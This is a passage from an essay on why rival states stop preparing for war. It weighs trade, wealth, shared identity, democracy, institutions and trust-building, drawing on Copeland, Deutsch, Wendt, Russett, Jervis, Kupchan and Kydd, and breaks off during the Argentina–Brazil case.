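Gartzke and Mousseau measure economies as they are, but Dale Copeland argues in *Economic Interdependence and War* that what matters is the trade a government expects. Liberals say trade makes war costly, while realists say it makes states vulnerable and so tempts them to seize what they need. Jack Snyder, reviewing the book in *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict*, thinks considerable evidence supports both views. Copeland tries to explain when each is right, using cases from the Napoleonic Wars to the Cold War.

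Some made-up numbers show how the theory works. Suppose trade makes a country 10 units better off than if it had never traded. If its partners cut it off, it is 15 units worse off than if it had never traded, because it has closed its farms and built factories that need foreign ore. If p is the chance that trade continues, the expected value of staying at peace is 10p − 15(1 − p). This is 7.5 when p is 0.9 and −7.5 when p is 0.3. If a war would leave the country 5 units worse off, peace is the better choice in the first case, but war looks better in the second, even though the country trades the same amount in both.

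Copeland assumes that states mainly want security, as Hu (2021) explains in a Chinese review of the book, and describes a "trade-security dilemma". A country that depends on imports may build a navy to protect them. Its suppliers see the navy as a threat and restrict trade, which confirms the country's original fear. Two security-seeking states could fall into this partly economic security dilemma.

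### 1914

Any theory that trade prevents war has to account for 1914. Germany was Russia's largest trading partner and one of Britain's best customers, yet it went to war with both within a week.

Gartzke and Lupu (2011), in *Economic Interdependence and the First World War*, argue that the war started where trade was weak. The western powers, which traded heavily with each other, had settled a series of crises, such as those over Morocco, without fighting. Crises among the eastern European states, which traded less, regularly turned violent, and the fighting in 1914 began between two of them, Austria-Hungary and Serbia. Alliances then spread the war. Germany and Russia had promised more and more support to their weaker partners, and so let states with little to lose decide whether they went to war.

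This explains where the war began better than why it spread. Germany's leaders encouraged Austria-Hungary to attack Serbia and then invaded Belgium and France under their own plan, so Germany was not dragged in by a small ally. Trade between Austria-Hungary and Serbia was also weak partly because of their hostility. Serbia had sold most of its exports to Austria-Hungary until 1906, when Vienna closed the border to Serbian livestock in a dispute known as the Pig War. Serbia found other buyers, and Vienna lost much of its economic hold over the country.

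Copeland's explanation is that German leaders expected trade to get worse. Germany imported much of its food and raw materials, its rivals had raised tariffs, and some British politicians wanted to favour trade within the empire. Germany also had reason to fear a blockade. Branko Milanovic's *free trade and war* describes the historian Avner Offer's finding that Britain planned between 1905 and 1914 to cut off Germany's food supply if war came. Offer thinks specialisation through trade made Germany vulnerable.

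But the British plans stayed secret until the 1960s, and a blockade would follow only if there was a war, which should have made Germany more reluctant to start one. In the months before the war, the German chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, feared that within two or three years the Russian army would be too strong to beat. That fear was a motive for preventive war, whatever Germany expected about trade. Expectations about trade may have made German leaders gloomier about the long run, but there is little evidence that those expectations were decisive in July 1914.

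Copeland's theory fits Germany and Japan in the 1930s better. Both depended on imports, both saw other countries close their markets during the Depression, and both set out to seize their own sources of supply. But a government's expectations are hard to observe, and a historian who knows a war broke out can usually find records of an official who was pessimistic about the future.

### Tariffs and economic coercion since 2025

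In 2025 the United States put tariffs on most of its trading partners, including Canada, which sends it about three-quarters of its exports. Donald Trump said he would use "economic force", not military force, to bring Canada into the United States. Canada answered with tariffs of its own and looked for other customers.

This is a problem for Mousseau's theory. Mousseau and colleagues write that leaders of contract-based countries can have no interest in harming each other's economies, and must avoid even seeming to threaten to. The United States, which has one of the most contract-based economies in the world, both threatened and harmed the economy of a contract-based neighbour. The theory could survive as a claim about war alone, but it would lose its most interesting claim, that such countries want each other to prosper.

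Copeland's theory explains more of what happened. Canadians came to expect less from trade with the United States and tried to depend on it less. But Canada is too weak to consider seizing anything, so its behaviour cannot show whether poor trade expectations lead to war.

The quarrel between the United States and China is a closer test. In April 2025 each raised tariffs on the other above 100 per cent, and China began requiring licences for exports of several rare earths, metals that carmakers and arms manufacturers need for magnets. Some car factories ran short within weeks. The two governments agreed a truce in May, and another after a second round in the autumn. The damage each could do to the other restrained them both, as Cobden would have expected, but it also gave each a reason to find other suppliers. Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman warned in 2019 that states controlling the hubs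 of a global network would use them as weapons. When states do this, their partners have good reason to lower their estimate of p.

### Poor friends and rich rivals

Countries seem able to form security communities without being rich by today's standards. By the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates, Canada in 1870 and Norway in 1905 had average incomes close to India's around 2000. Canada stopped preparing for war with the United States in the 1870s, and Norway and Sweden resolved their 1905 crisis without fighting. All four countries were fairly prosperous for their time, so one could argue that relative wealth is what matters. That argument fits Argentina and Brazil less well. They reached what Goertz and colleagues call warm peace in 1986, when both had heavy foreign debts and very high inflation. Trade between them grew rapidly only after they founded the Mercosur trade bloc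 in 1991.

Wealth and trade are not sufficient either. Turkey entered a customs union with the European Union, to which Greece belongs, at the end of 1995. A month later Greece and Turkey nearly went to war over two uninhabited islets. In 2017 Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain closed their borders to Qatar, a fellow member of their regional bloc and one of the world's richest countries per head. China is Taiwan's largest trading partner and still threatens to invade it.

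Gulf wealth comes mostly from oil, which fits both Mousseau's theory and the argument that conquest is profitable when wealth is in the ground. Greece and Turkey had an unsettled border, and China claims the whole of Taiwan. Trade did not remove these disputes. Gartzke's finding that rich neighbours fight less over territory may therefore partly reflect the fact that most rich neighbours in his sample had already settled their borders.

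### Cause, support or result

Trade and peace go together partly because peace encourages trade, since firms avoid countries that their own government may soon be fighting. Gartzke and Lupu cite a 2004 study by Omar Keshk, Brian Pollins and Rafael Reuveny, who found better evidence that conflict reduces trade than that trade reduces conflict. A 2007 study by Michael Ward and two co-authors found no link between trade and conflict after allowing for geography and for the way disputes involving the same country affect each other. Peace also makes countries richer because they can spend defence money on other things, as Canada did with the loan first meant for forts.

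West Germany is the strongest example of wealth as a cause. By 1950 it had taken in about eight million Germans expelled from the east, many of whom wanted their homes back. In the 1953 election a party that spoke for them won 5.9 per cent of the vote. Four years later, with the economy booming and jobs and housing easier to find, it won 4.6 per cent and lost all its seats. Growth was not the only reason for the party's decline, since Konrad Adenauer had also recruited some of its leaders. But a poor West Germany would probably have had a larger party demanding land from Poland, and its neighbours would have been slower to trust it.

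Wealth is therefore better described as supporting these communities than as creating them. It made settled borders easier to accept and gave voters something to lose, but in the cases outside Western Europe the two sides usually stopped preparing for war before they became rich or traded much. Greece's debt crisis was a partial test of whether peace in Western Europe survives a loss of wealth. After 2010 Greece lost about a quarter of its output, and many Greeks blamed Germany. Protesters carried pictures of Angela Merkel in Nazi uniform, and the Greek government demanded reparations for the wartime occupation. Greece still kept its forces directed at Turkey, though this is a weak test because Greece and Germany share no border.

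## Did shared identity, democracy or institutions produce them?

Neighbours usually stopped preparing for war before they became rich or traded much with each other, so wealth and trade probably weren't the cause. The cause may instead have been a shared identity, democracy or joint institutions. By the 1970s France and West Germany had all three, as well as American protection, which makes it hard to separate the causes there. Cases where one of these factors was missing are more useful for telling them apart.

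### What Deutsch's team looked for

Karl Deutsch developed his theory at Princeton in 1953 and 1954, drawing on the findings of an interdisciplinary group, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Karl Wolfgang Deutsch* (2024). Most of his seven co-authors were historians. The team chose about ten cases with known outcomes from the history of the North Atlantic area in which peoples had united or separated, including the union of England and Scotland, the unifications of Germany and Italy, and the end of the Habsburg Empire. They compared unions that lasted with unions that failed and looked for conditions that the successes shared.

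States that merged needed about a dozen such conditions. States that kept their own governments needed only three. Their main political values had to be compatible, and each government had to be able to respond to the others' needs and messages quickly, adequately and without violence, and to predict how the others would behave. Robert Bewick quotes these three conditions from the book in his student essay *Considering its Eurocentric origins, can the Security Communities theory be successfully applied* (E-International Relations). Deutsch's team therefore found pluralistic communities "somewhat easier to attain and easier to preserve" than amalgamated ones.

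Wiberg gives a good example of responsiveness. In the 1980s the Danish and Swedish governments quarrelled in heated language over the right to drill for oil near the Danish island of Hesselø. Opposition leaders in both countries called their own governments clumsy and inflexible, and newspapers in the other country quoted them. A compromise soon followed, in which Denmark kept its economic zone and Sweden got fishing rights in a strip of the Baltic.

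Responsiveness is a weak explanation, however, because it comes close to restating what Deutsch wanted to explain. Governments that respond to each other "without resort to violence" are already at peace. Compatible values are too loose an explanation, since a historian who knows that two countries stayed at peace can nearly always find values they shared. Deutsch also drew a wrong conclusion from his measures of traffic between societies. Adler and Barnett note that he concluded in 1966 that European integration had effectively stopped by 1958, the year the common market began.

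The team found only one pluralistic security community that had ended in war, between Austria and Prussia, and doubted that it had ever been such a community. The two states had belonged to the German Confederation since 1815 and shared a language, but they fought each other in 1866.

### Adler and Barnett's three tiers

Adler and Barnett tried to turn Deutsch's list into a sequence of causes, which they arranged in three tiers.

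| Tier | What it contains | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A common threat, new technology, economic change, migration, or a new way of seeing the world | Gives states a reason to coordinate |
| 2 | Power and shared ideas, together with exchanges between societies, international organisations and learning | Changes how the states see each other |
| 3 | Trust and a collective identity | Produces dependable expectations of peaceful change |

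Most of the explanation lies in the second tier. Strong states can push weaker ones to cooperate, but they can also attract them. Western Europe attracted the former Soviet allies, who applied to join before anyone had invited them. Organisations at first let states check on each other. Later they help officials learn how their counterparts think, and the checking matters less.

In the third tier, some trust has to come before a collective identity, because people seldom identify with those they fear. The two then strengthen each other. A government with inspectors in every factory does not yet need much trust.

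The Nordic states fit this scheme badly. They shared no threat until the Cold War, long after they had stopped fearing each other. Adler and Barnett also expect a strong core state, but Wiberg finds none. Sweden had the largest army in the nineteenth century, Denmark was richer, and Norway was the first to make its government answer to parliament. When Sweden tried to lead, its neighbours thought it "too big for its boots".

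Adler and Barnett could answer that they never claimed there was only one path, since they say that similar communities can have very different beginnings. That makes their scheme hard to refute, and more useful as a list of things to look for than as an explanation of why one pair of states made peace and another did not.

### Wendt on friends and enemies

Neither Deutsch nor Adler and Barnett explain why a change of identity could overcome anarchy. Alexander Wendt, a political scientist, addressed this question in his 1992 article "Anarchy Is What States Make of It". He argued that states learn whom to fear from how they treat one another, not simply from the absence of a world government. Two states that meet for the first time have no reason to assume the worst, but if one makes a threatening gesture and the other responds in kind, each soon has evidence that the other is an enemy.

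In a 1999 book Wendt described three kinds of anarchy. States that see each other as enemies expect no limits on violence. Those that see each other as rivals sometimes fight but accept each other's right to exist. Those that see each other as friends settle disputes without force and help each other against attack. A pluralistic security community belongs to the last kind. In a much-quoted example, Wendt wrote that 500 British nuclear weapons worry Americans less than five North Korean ones.

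The example shows that governments do not judge threats by counting weapons, but it does not show that identity makes the difference. Britain buys its submarine missiles from the United States and has depended on American help since the 1940s. France is a better test because it had its own nuclear weapons and resented American leadership when it left NATO's military command in the 1960s. Adler and Barnett point out that its allies still did not see it as a threat to their survival.

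Dale Copeland raised the most serious objection to Wendt in 2000. A state with hostile aims will also try to look friendly, so its neighbours cannot reliably infer its identity from its behaviour. Even if they judge it correctly, the next government may be different. Wendt describes a dissolved security dilemma but explains less about how a cautious government could safely reach that point.

### Does shared culture come before peace or after it?

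A common culture had not kept Danes and Swedes from fighting each other for centuries, but after 1814 writers began to present the Norse gods and the Icelandic sagas as a past that Danes, Norwegians and Swedes shared. In 1829 the Swedish poet Esaias Tegnér gave his Danish colleague Adam Oehlenschläger an honorary doctorate in Lund cathedral and declared in verse that the time of division was past. Few of the old stories were about peace, and Wiberg thinks they mattered because they were shared. By the end of the century the idea of Nordic kinship had spread from students to trade unions, churches and the cooperative movement, and it gave Swedes and Norwegians some reason to hold back from war when their union ended in 1905.

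Wiberg distinguishes shared identities, which partly overlap, from common identities, which replace earlier ones. Nordic identity was shared, so Danes could adopt it and remain Danish. In *From Fratricide to Security Community*, Browning and Joenniemi (2012) argue that too much similarity can cause trouble. People who feel that a close neighbour is erasing their distinctness may lash out to restore it, an idea they take partly from Freud's phrase "the narcissism of minor differences". In their view, Nordic peace came from treating differences as harmless, and hardly anyone was trying to solve a security problem.

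Norwegian suspicion of Scandinavianism fits this argument well, but there is less support for the claim that security hardly came into it. Browning and Joenniemi themselves report that Norway and Sweden kept defensive war plans against each other for several decades after 1905, and that Norwegians also worried about Finland between the world wars. The war plans are a reason to date the end of the dilemma between Norway and Sweden late in that period, and they show that military wariness can last long after poets and students have formed friendly ties.

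Shared identity has not been enough to produce a security community in other regions. Arab governments spoke of one Arab nation throughout the 1950s and 1960s, and this often made their quarrels worse, because each claimed a say in the others' affairs. The small Gulf monarchies have much the same religion, language and form of government, but Michael Barnett and Gregory Gause, writing in Adler and Barnett's volume, found that cooperation among them stalled partly because the rulers could not agree to stay out of each other's domestic politics.

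The United States and Mexico may show that a shared identity is not necessary either. Guadalupe Gonzalez and Stephan Haggard conclude in the same volume that both countries have ruled out force against each other since the early 1940s, as Deutsch thought, although they have little trust and no common identity. Mexico could not win a war with the United States, so its restraint is weak evidence of how it sees its neighbour. American restraint is more informative because the United States could use force and had done so. It took half of Mexico's territory in the 1840s and sent troops back during the First World War, but later stopped using force without coming to think of Mexicans as kin.

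### The democratic peace

The finding that democracies rarely if ever fight each other is among the best supported in the study of war. Bruce Russett set out the basic figures in *Grasping the Democratic Peace* (1993). For each year from 1946 to 1986, he recorded the most serious event between each pair of states that were neighbours or included a major power.

| Most serious event of the year | Both states democratic | At least one not democratic |
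|---|---|---|
| War | 0 | 32 |
| Use of force short of war | 8 | 513 |
| Display of force | 4 | 116 |
| Threat of force | 2 | 39 |
| No dispute | 3,864 | 24,503 |

Democratic pairs used force short of war about a tenth as often as other pairs, and they had no wars. They make up 13 per cent of the table, so if its 32 wars between pairs had fallen at random, the chance of none falling on a democratic pair would be about 1 per cent. But several of the 32 were part of the same larger war, such as Korea, where many countries fought on each side. If we count the 32 as twenty separate wars, the chance rises to about 6 per cent. The absence of wars is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and much of the argument depends on the smaller disputes.

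A third factor could still cause both democracy and peace. The 2021 study that used a method from smoking research calculated that such a factor would have to be 47 times more common among democratic pairs than among other pairs to explain away the link. Few plausible factors come close to that ratio.

Definitions complicate the rule that democracies don't fight each other. Germany in 1914 had an elected parliament and votes for all adult men, but the Kaiser appointed the chancellor and controlled the army. India and Pakistan both had elected governments when they fought at Kargil in 1999. Scholars can usually find a reason to include or exclude such cases, depending on whether they want to refute the rule or defend it.

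In the 1990s, Henry Farber and Joanne Gowa found no reliable difference between democratic and other pairs of states in how often they went to war before 1914. They thought democracies kept the peace with each other after 1945 because most of them were allies against the Soviet Union. Democracies have remained at peace with each other since the Soviet Union collapsed, which counts against this view, but most of them have also remained allies.

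### Layne's four crises

In 1994 Christopher Layne, a realist, tested the theory another way. Statistics can show that democracies did not fight, but not why, so he studied four crises in which two democracies nearly went to war. He reasoned that if shared values had kept the peace, the public should have been conciliatory, and leaders should have avoided threats and looked for compromise. If power had kept it, the weaker or more distracted side should have given way.

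Two of the crises were between Britain and the United States. In 1861 the Union seized Confederate envoys, which infuriated the British public, and Lincoln released them because he could not fight Britain and the Confederacy at once. In the Venezuelan boundary dispute of 1895, Britain gave way because it had other rivals to worry about. In 1898 a French expedition of about 150 men reached Fashoda on the upper Nile, and Britain demanded that it leave. France, whose navy was much weaker, withdrew. In 1923 French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr to force Germany to pay its war reparations. Germany was by then a democracy, but it had no army able to resist, and more than a hundred Germans died during the occupation.

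Russett replied that nobody had denied that power matters, and that none of these crises had ended in war. John Owen's answer, in the same journal issue as Layne's article, was that democracies trust each other only when they recognise each other as democracies. Americans who went to war in 1812 saw Britain as a despotic monarchy. By 1895 many Americans saw it as a fellow democracy, and newspapers, churches and businessmen in both countries campaigned for a settlement once the danger became clear.

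Layne is probably right about how the crises ended. Leaders counted ships and soldiers, and shared values did not stop them from making threats. The crises are weaker evidence about what came afterwards. British weakness in 1895, for instance, does not explain why the peace with the United States lasted into the 1920s.

The 1923 occupation of the Ruhr is the strongest evidence against the view that democracy dissolves a security dilemma. Germany's elections did not make French leaders trust it more, and German democracy lasted only ten more years. Their doubts were reasonable, because a neighbour needs to know whether a democracy will last and cannot learn that from an election.

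Several neighbours have also stopped fearing each other without both being democracies. In 1864, when Danes were hoping for Swedish troops, Sweden's parliament still sat as four estates of nobles, clergy, townsmen and farmers. Argentina and Brazil settled their dispute over dams on the Paraná river in 1979 under military governments and signed a nuclear cooperation agreement the next year. The two countries grew closer after civilians took over in the 1980s, and Andrew Hurrell, who wrote the South American chapter in Adler and Barnett's volume, thinks democracy changed how they understood their interests. The Southeast Asian states have also avoided war with each other, though many were never liberal.

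In an essay for E-International Relations, Bewick concludes that Deutsch was describing democracies without saying so. Most of the communities that have lasted have been made up of democracies. One way democracy helps is that opposition politicians and a free press can contradict a government that exaggerates a threat, and foreigners can hear them do it, as the Hesselø dispute illustrates. Democracy seems to have helped sustain peace in these communities more often than it started it.

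### Do international organisations prevent disputes?

Russett, John Oneal and David Davis published the best-known statistical case for institutions in 1998. They took the same kind of pairs of states as in Russett's earlier table, over roughly the same years, and counted the intergovernmental organisations that both states belonged to. Pairs with more shared memberships had fewer militarised disputes, even after allowing for democracy, trade, alliances and relative power. Russett and his colleagues presented this as support for Kant, who had expected peace to rest on republican government, commerce and a league of states.

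Counting the international organisations that two states both belong to treats a whaling commission and a military alliance as equal. In 2004 Charles Boehmer, Erik Gartzke and Timothy Nordstrom found that the number of shared memberships had no dependable effect on peace. Only some organisations seemed to matter, mainly those that dealt with security and had strong permanent structures, and they worked less well when their members disagreed. In 2006 Jon Pevehouse and Bruce Russett found that organisations made up mostly of democracies were linked to peace, while others were not.

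All of these studies are hard to interpret because states choose which organisations to join. Friendly states set up more of them together, so shared membership may only reflect a peace that already existed. The Nordic Council, for example, was founded 138 years after the last Nordic war, so it did not end Nordic wars. Its founders also kept defence off the agenda so that Finland, which had to consider Soviet objections, could take part.

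### "False promise" or useful information?

John Mearsheimer made the broader realist case in his 1994 article "The False Promise of International Institutions". He argued that strong states create institutions to serve their own interests, and that the institutions have little effect of their own. In his view, NATO kept the peace in Western Europe because it was a vehicle for American power. He also thought that defenders of institutions misunderstood the problem by focusing on cheating, which inspectors can catch. He argued that two states may both keep an agreement and still fall out if one gains more and could later use the advantage to build weapons.

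Robert Keohane and Lisa Martin replied the following year, asking why governments would spend so much money and effort on institutions that do nothing. They accepted that power shapes institutions, but held that institutions then change what governments know and therefore what they do. This also applies when a state fears that its partner is gaining more, because an institution can collect the reliable figures the state needs. The European Coal and Steel Community, which could demand production figures from every steel firm, did this for France and Germany.

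Mearsheimer replied that the institutionalists' evidence came mostly from economic cooperation, where less is at stake than in security, and included little to show that institutions had prevented a war. That criticism was fair in 1995 and largely still is, as the rivalry between Greece and Turkey inside NATO shows.

Institutions may still matter as a way for a strong state to reassure weak ones. Wiberg writes that a small state beside a threatening great power could once become a satellite, stay neutral alone, or join a rival great power, and all three often ended badly. After 1945 it could also join an organisation that included the great power and bound it. Germany's western neighbours chose this, and so did every West German government. NATO also gave West Germany a voice in nuclear planning, which reduced its reasons for wanting its own bomb.

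An institution can restrain a great power only if that power is willing to be bound and its neighbours believe it will stay bound. Wiberg noted in 2004 that the Baltic states and Poland had little enthusiasm for any organisation that included Russia, so an institution there would have lacked the trust it needs.

### Jervis on peace among the leading powers

Robert Jervis returned to the security dilemma in his presidential address to the American Political Science Association, *Theories of War in an Era of Leading-Power Peace* (2002). He observed that the United States, Western Europe and Japan formed a security community. Smaller states had done this before, but these were the most powerful states in the world, and such states had always been each other's natural rivals. *Jervis* (2008), a blogger's notes on the address, quotes his conclusion that their community was "a proof by existence"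 that peace can exist without coercion or central authority.

Constructivists, one of three schools of thought Jervis compared, hold that shared ideas shape what states want, and they credit changed norms and identities. The world wars discredited military glory, and Germans and Japanese no longer think of themselves as warrior nations. It is hard to know whether these changes in ideas produced the security community or simply followed from defeat, occupation and the cost of the wars. Japan shares neither a religion nor a language with the other members and belongs to no regional body like the European Union. If identity holds it in the community, that identity must be political rather than cultural.

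Liberals credit democracy, trade and membership of international organisations. The community fits this account because all its members are democracies with market economies, but Japan and West Germany became democracies under American occupation.

Realists credit American dominance and nuclear weapons. American protection meant that Japan and Germany did not need to arm against their neighbours, and a Pentagon planning draft leaked in 1992 proposed discouraging other advanced countries from challenging American leadership. But dominance can explain at most why the other members did not fight each other, not why they did not fear the United States, which was far stronger than any of them and had troops in several of them.

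An older debate concerned the role of nuclear weapons. Jervis argued in *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* that they made the superpowers careful, since a state that overreached risked total destruction. John Mueller disagreed in *Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons*. The Second World War had killed some 50 million people, and he thought few who remembered it would have wanted another, with or without the bomb. He compared nuclear and conventional war to jumping from a fiftieth-floor window and a fifth-floor one, which sensible people avoid equally. However, leaders have sometimes expected a conventional war to be short and easy, as Hitler did when he attacked Poland in 1939, and nobody can expect that of a nuclear war.

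Fear of destruction cannot explain the security community. The United States and the Soviet Union had far more nuclear weapons than anyone else, and they spent forty years preparing to use them on each other. Germany and Japan had no nuclear weapons and did not fear their partners.

Jervis's own explanation combined the destructiveness of war, the gains from peace and the values that members share. The games in his 1978 article help show why he needed all three. The destructiveness of war can by itself produce a game of Chicken, as it did between the superpowers over Berlin and Cuba. Gains from peace give both sides a reason to cooperate instead. Shared values remove much of the temptation to exploit the other side, because a government that sees no glory in conquest, and whose voters would be ashamed of it, has little to gain from attacking a defenceless neighbour. With all three, neither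 side is tempted to attack, and each can see that the other is not tempted either.

This explanation describes Western Europe and Japan persuasively, but it explains long-standing communities better than it explains how they began. Norway and Sweden, for example, had no nuclear weapons and little trade with each other. The explanation is also hard to test, because the members acquired all three factors within about twenty years, under American protection, and an explanation with so many parts can fit a single case in several ways.

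In *Force in Our Times* (2011), Jervis still considered the community central and counted it among the reasons why war between states had become rare, even as the United States, Britain and France kept sending forces abroad. His description of its members as the leading powers is less accurate now. Mearsheimer's *War and International Politics* (2025) dates China's and Russia's return to great-power status to about 2017, and neither has ever belonged to the community. War between the United States and either of them would be at least as costly as war inside the community, yet all three governments still plan for it.

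## By what steps do rivals come to trust each other?

A government that wants to stop arming against a rival has to judge whether the rival is peaceful or, as Copeland warned, only pretending to be. Kupchan (2010), in *How Enemies Become Friends*, looked for an answer in twenty historical cases, while Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, derived one using game theory.

### Kupchan's four phases

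Kupchan thinks rivals become friends in steps, starting with one government's self-interest and ending with a change in how the two peoples see each other.

| Phase | What happens | What each side comes to believe |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral accommodation | A state with too many enemies makes a concession to one of them | The other may mean no harm on this issue |
| Reciprocal restraint | The two states trade concessions and begin to expect them | The other's wider aims are peaceful |
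| Societal integration | Officials, firms and citizens deal with each other routinely | The other's political system makes it trustworthy |
| New narratives | Politicians, teachers and newspapers describe the other country as a friend or relative | The two peoples belong together |

The first concession usually comes from need. Britain gave way to the United States over Venezuela in 1896 because it wanted fewer commitments in the Western Hemisphere, not because it was planning a lasting partnership. To work as a peace offering, a concession should give up something valuable and be hard to reverse, as when a state pulls down forts or leaves disputed land. A state that planned to attack would be unlikely to make such a concession.

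Kupchan found that the stronger side usually makes the first concession. It is in less danger if it misjudges its rival, and the rival is less likely to mistake the concession for surrender. He illustrates this with the film *The Hunt for Red October*, in which an American submarine captain deliberately makes a noise that gives away his position to a Soviet captain who may want to defect. The American can take the risk partly because he already has the Soviet boat within range.

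Governments tend to keep the first two phases out of public view, because nationalists will call any concession weakness. Once restraint has produced results, leaders can defend it openly, and firms that profit from easier trade lobby to ease it further. Stories about the relationship change last. By the early twentieth century, British and American writers were emphasizing Anglo-Saxon kinship and describing war between the two countries as fratricide.

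In this sequence, politics comes before trade. Kupchan argues in his first chapter, published online as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Excerpt*, that commerce can strengthen a peace only after governments have brought their rivalry under control. The North American and Nordic cases fit this order well.

Charles Kupchan's cases range from the Swiss cantons to the Gulf monarchies. He uses "rapprochement" for rivals that stand down without building common rules, and "union" for what Deutsch called an amalgamated security community.

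| | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Rapprochement | United States and Britain, 1895–1906; Norway and Sweden, 1905–35; Argentina and Brazil, 1979–98 | Britain and Japan, 1902–23; China and the Soviet Union, 1949–60 |
| Security community | Concert of Europe, 1815–48; European Community, 1949–63; ASEAN, the Southeast Asian association, since 1967 | Concert of Europe, 1848–53; Gulf Cooperation Council, since 1981 |
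| Union | Swiss Confederation, 1291–1848; Iroquois Confederation, 1450–1777; United Arab Emirates, since 1971; United States, 1789; Italy, 1861; Germany, 1871 | Egypt and Syria, 1958–61; Senegal and Gambia, 1982–89; American Civil War, 1861; Singapore's expulsion from Malaysia, 1965 |

Kupchan concludes from these comparisons that stable peace requires compatible social orders, so that contact does not threaten the powerful groups in either country, as well as some common culture. Britain sought better relations with both the United States and Japan around 1900, and he thinks racial difference helps explain why only the American friendship lasted. Democracy helps but is not necessary, because autocracies have also shown restraint abroad.

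The claim about culture is weaker than it looks because Kupchan's sample excludes peace that followed defeat and occupation, which he considers partly artificial. This leaves out the best-known counterexample, the United States and Japan after 1945.

In Taliaferro, Anderson and colleagues (2012), *Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 4*, Stacie Goddard argues that strategic calculation explains Britain's retreat without appealing to Anglo-Saxon feeling, and that Kupchan's theory has so many variables that it is hard to imagine a case that would contradict it. Seva Gunitsky thinks the Concert of Europe had neither of the conditions the theory calls necessary. He also doubts that ASEAN was a security community, given the border dispute between Thailand and Cambodia. The two countries fought over that border in 2025. Kupchan replies that he was trying to solve a problem, not to build a simple theory,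 and he does not claim to predict where peace will form. His phases describe well how a peace deepens, but they do less to explain why one first concession is returned and another exploited.

### When is trusting a rival worth the risk?

In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), Kydd treats trust as the belief that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it. He starts from the games that Jervis used. A security-seeking state likes mutual cooperation (CC) best, whereas a greedy state would rather arm while the other holds back (DC).

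Suppose a security-seeking state thinks there is a probability p that its rival will cooperate. If it cooperates too, it can expect p × CC + (1 − p) × CD, where CD is the result of holding back while the rival arms. If it defects, it can expect p × DC + (1 − p) × DD. Cooperating is the better choice when

p > (DD − CD) / [(CC − DC) + (DD − CD)]

A state that trusts a rival that then arms loses DD − CD, the difference between its payoffs from mutual defection and from cooperating alone. If it returns a rival's cooperation instead of exploiting it, it gains CC − DC, the difference between its payoffs from mutual cooperation and from defecting alone.

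Suppose a government's payoff is 10 if both sides hold back (CC), 5 if it alone arms (DC), 0 if both arm (DD) and −20 if it alone holds back (CD). It should then hold back only if it is more than 80 per cent sure that its rival is peaceful, since the threshold is 20 / (5 + 20), or 0.8. A government that is 70 per cent sure will still arm, and if its rival is peaceful and equally unsure, two states that both want peace end up in an arms race. If the payoff for holding back alone were −5 instead, the threshold would fall to 5 / (5 + 5), or 0.5, and both governments could hold back without having learned anything new about each other.

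Governments can make cooperation easier without changing rivals' opinions of each other, by limiting the damage from misplaced trust. The inspections, small steps and defensive weapons that Jervis discussed all do this, and the Rush-Bagot agreement did it by letting each side keep its old warships in storage.

Trusting the rival may still not be enough. Even a peaceful rival will arm if it fears you, so p depends on its opinion of you as well as on its aims. Each side has to trust the other and believe that the other trusts it.

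### What a concession reveals

Concessions can raise p itself. Suppose a government thinks its rival is equally likely to be greedy or security-seeking, and that 90 per cent of security-seekers would make a certain concession but only 30 per cent of greedy states would. Out of 100 such rivals, 45 of the 50 security-seekers and 15 of the 50 greedy states would concede. If the rival concedes, the chance that it is a security-seeker rises to 45 out of 60, or 0.75. A second, equally revealing concession raises it to 0.9. If we assume a security-seeker will go on to cooperate, two concessions are enough to pass the threshold of 0.8, but one is not.

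A refusal lowers trust more than a concession raises it. Only 5 of the 50 security-seekers would refuse, compared with 35 of the 50 greedy states, so a refusal lowers the estimated probability that the rival is a security-seeker from 0.5 to about 0.13. It therefore makes sense to ask for concessions that a peaceful rival could nearly always make safely.

The concession builds trust because 90 per cent of peaceful states would make it but only 30 per cent of greedy ones would. If 80 per cent of greedy states would make it, seeing it would raise the estimate only to 0.53. A very small concession builds little trust because a greedy state will also make it, to win trust that it can exploit later. A very large one fails because even a peaceful state will not dare to make it. Kydd showed that there is always a range in between, where peaceful states will take the risk and greedy ones will not,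 however little the two sides trust each other at first.

That range can be very narrow. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) models the game in two rounds, a first deal and then a main one. With its payoffs, if each side gives the other a one-in-three chance of being peaceful, the first deal separates peaceful states from greedy ones if it is between about two-thirds and twice as important as the main one. If the chance is one in ten, the first deal has to be between a fifth and a quarter as important. No government can measure a treaty's importance that finely, so pessimists may be right in practice even if Kydd is right in theory.

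Yoder and Haynes also paid 321 people, almost all undergraduates, to play the game. They told each player the odds that the partner was peaceful, and varied the stakes of the first round. As Kydd would expect, peaceful pairs did best after a first round with medium stakes. But even then they cooperated in the second round only a little over 40 per cent of the time, and with high initial trust the best rate was 54 per cent. Excessive suspicion cost some players money. In one high-trust version, a peaceful player could expect about 91 cents from cooperating at first and 65 cents from defecting, yet many defected.

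Students playing for a dollar are a poor stand-in for foreign ministers, who have more to lose and know their rivals far better. The players also could not talk to each other, as governments can. Talking may matter a good deal when one side misreads the other. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2025), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, find that rivals eventually cooperate when both know about the misperceptions between them, but can get trapped in conflict when the misperceptions are private.

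A government that is afraid to make concessions abroad may still be able to show its aims through domestic policy. According to Penn State's *McManus Publishes Article in APSR*, Roseanne McManus and her co-authors argue that such policies can reveal what a state wants without giving an untrustworthy rival anything to exploit. Between 1985 and 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev freed Soviet dissidents from internal exile and let more Jews emigrate. Western governments came to trust him more, and the Soviet Union was no easier to attack than before.

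### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil had not fought since the 1820s, but in the 1970s their armed forces still saw each other as likely enemies. Argentina objected to Itaipú, a huge dam that Brazil and Paraguay were building upstream on the Paraná River, and some Argentine officers feared that Brazil could use it to flood Buenos Aires.

Argentina and Brazil also refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most states promise not to build nuclear weapons. In the late 1970s Argentina secretly began building a plant at Pilcaniyeu, in Patagonia, to enrich uranium, a process that can produce reactor fuel or the material for a bomb. Brazil's armed forces started a secret enrichment programme, and the air force dug a deep shaft at Cachimbo, in the Amazon, suitable for a nuclear test.

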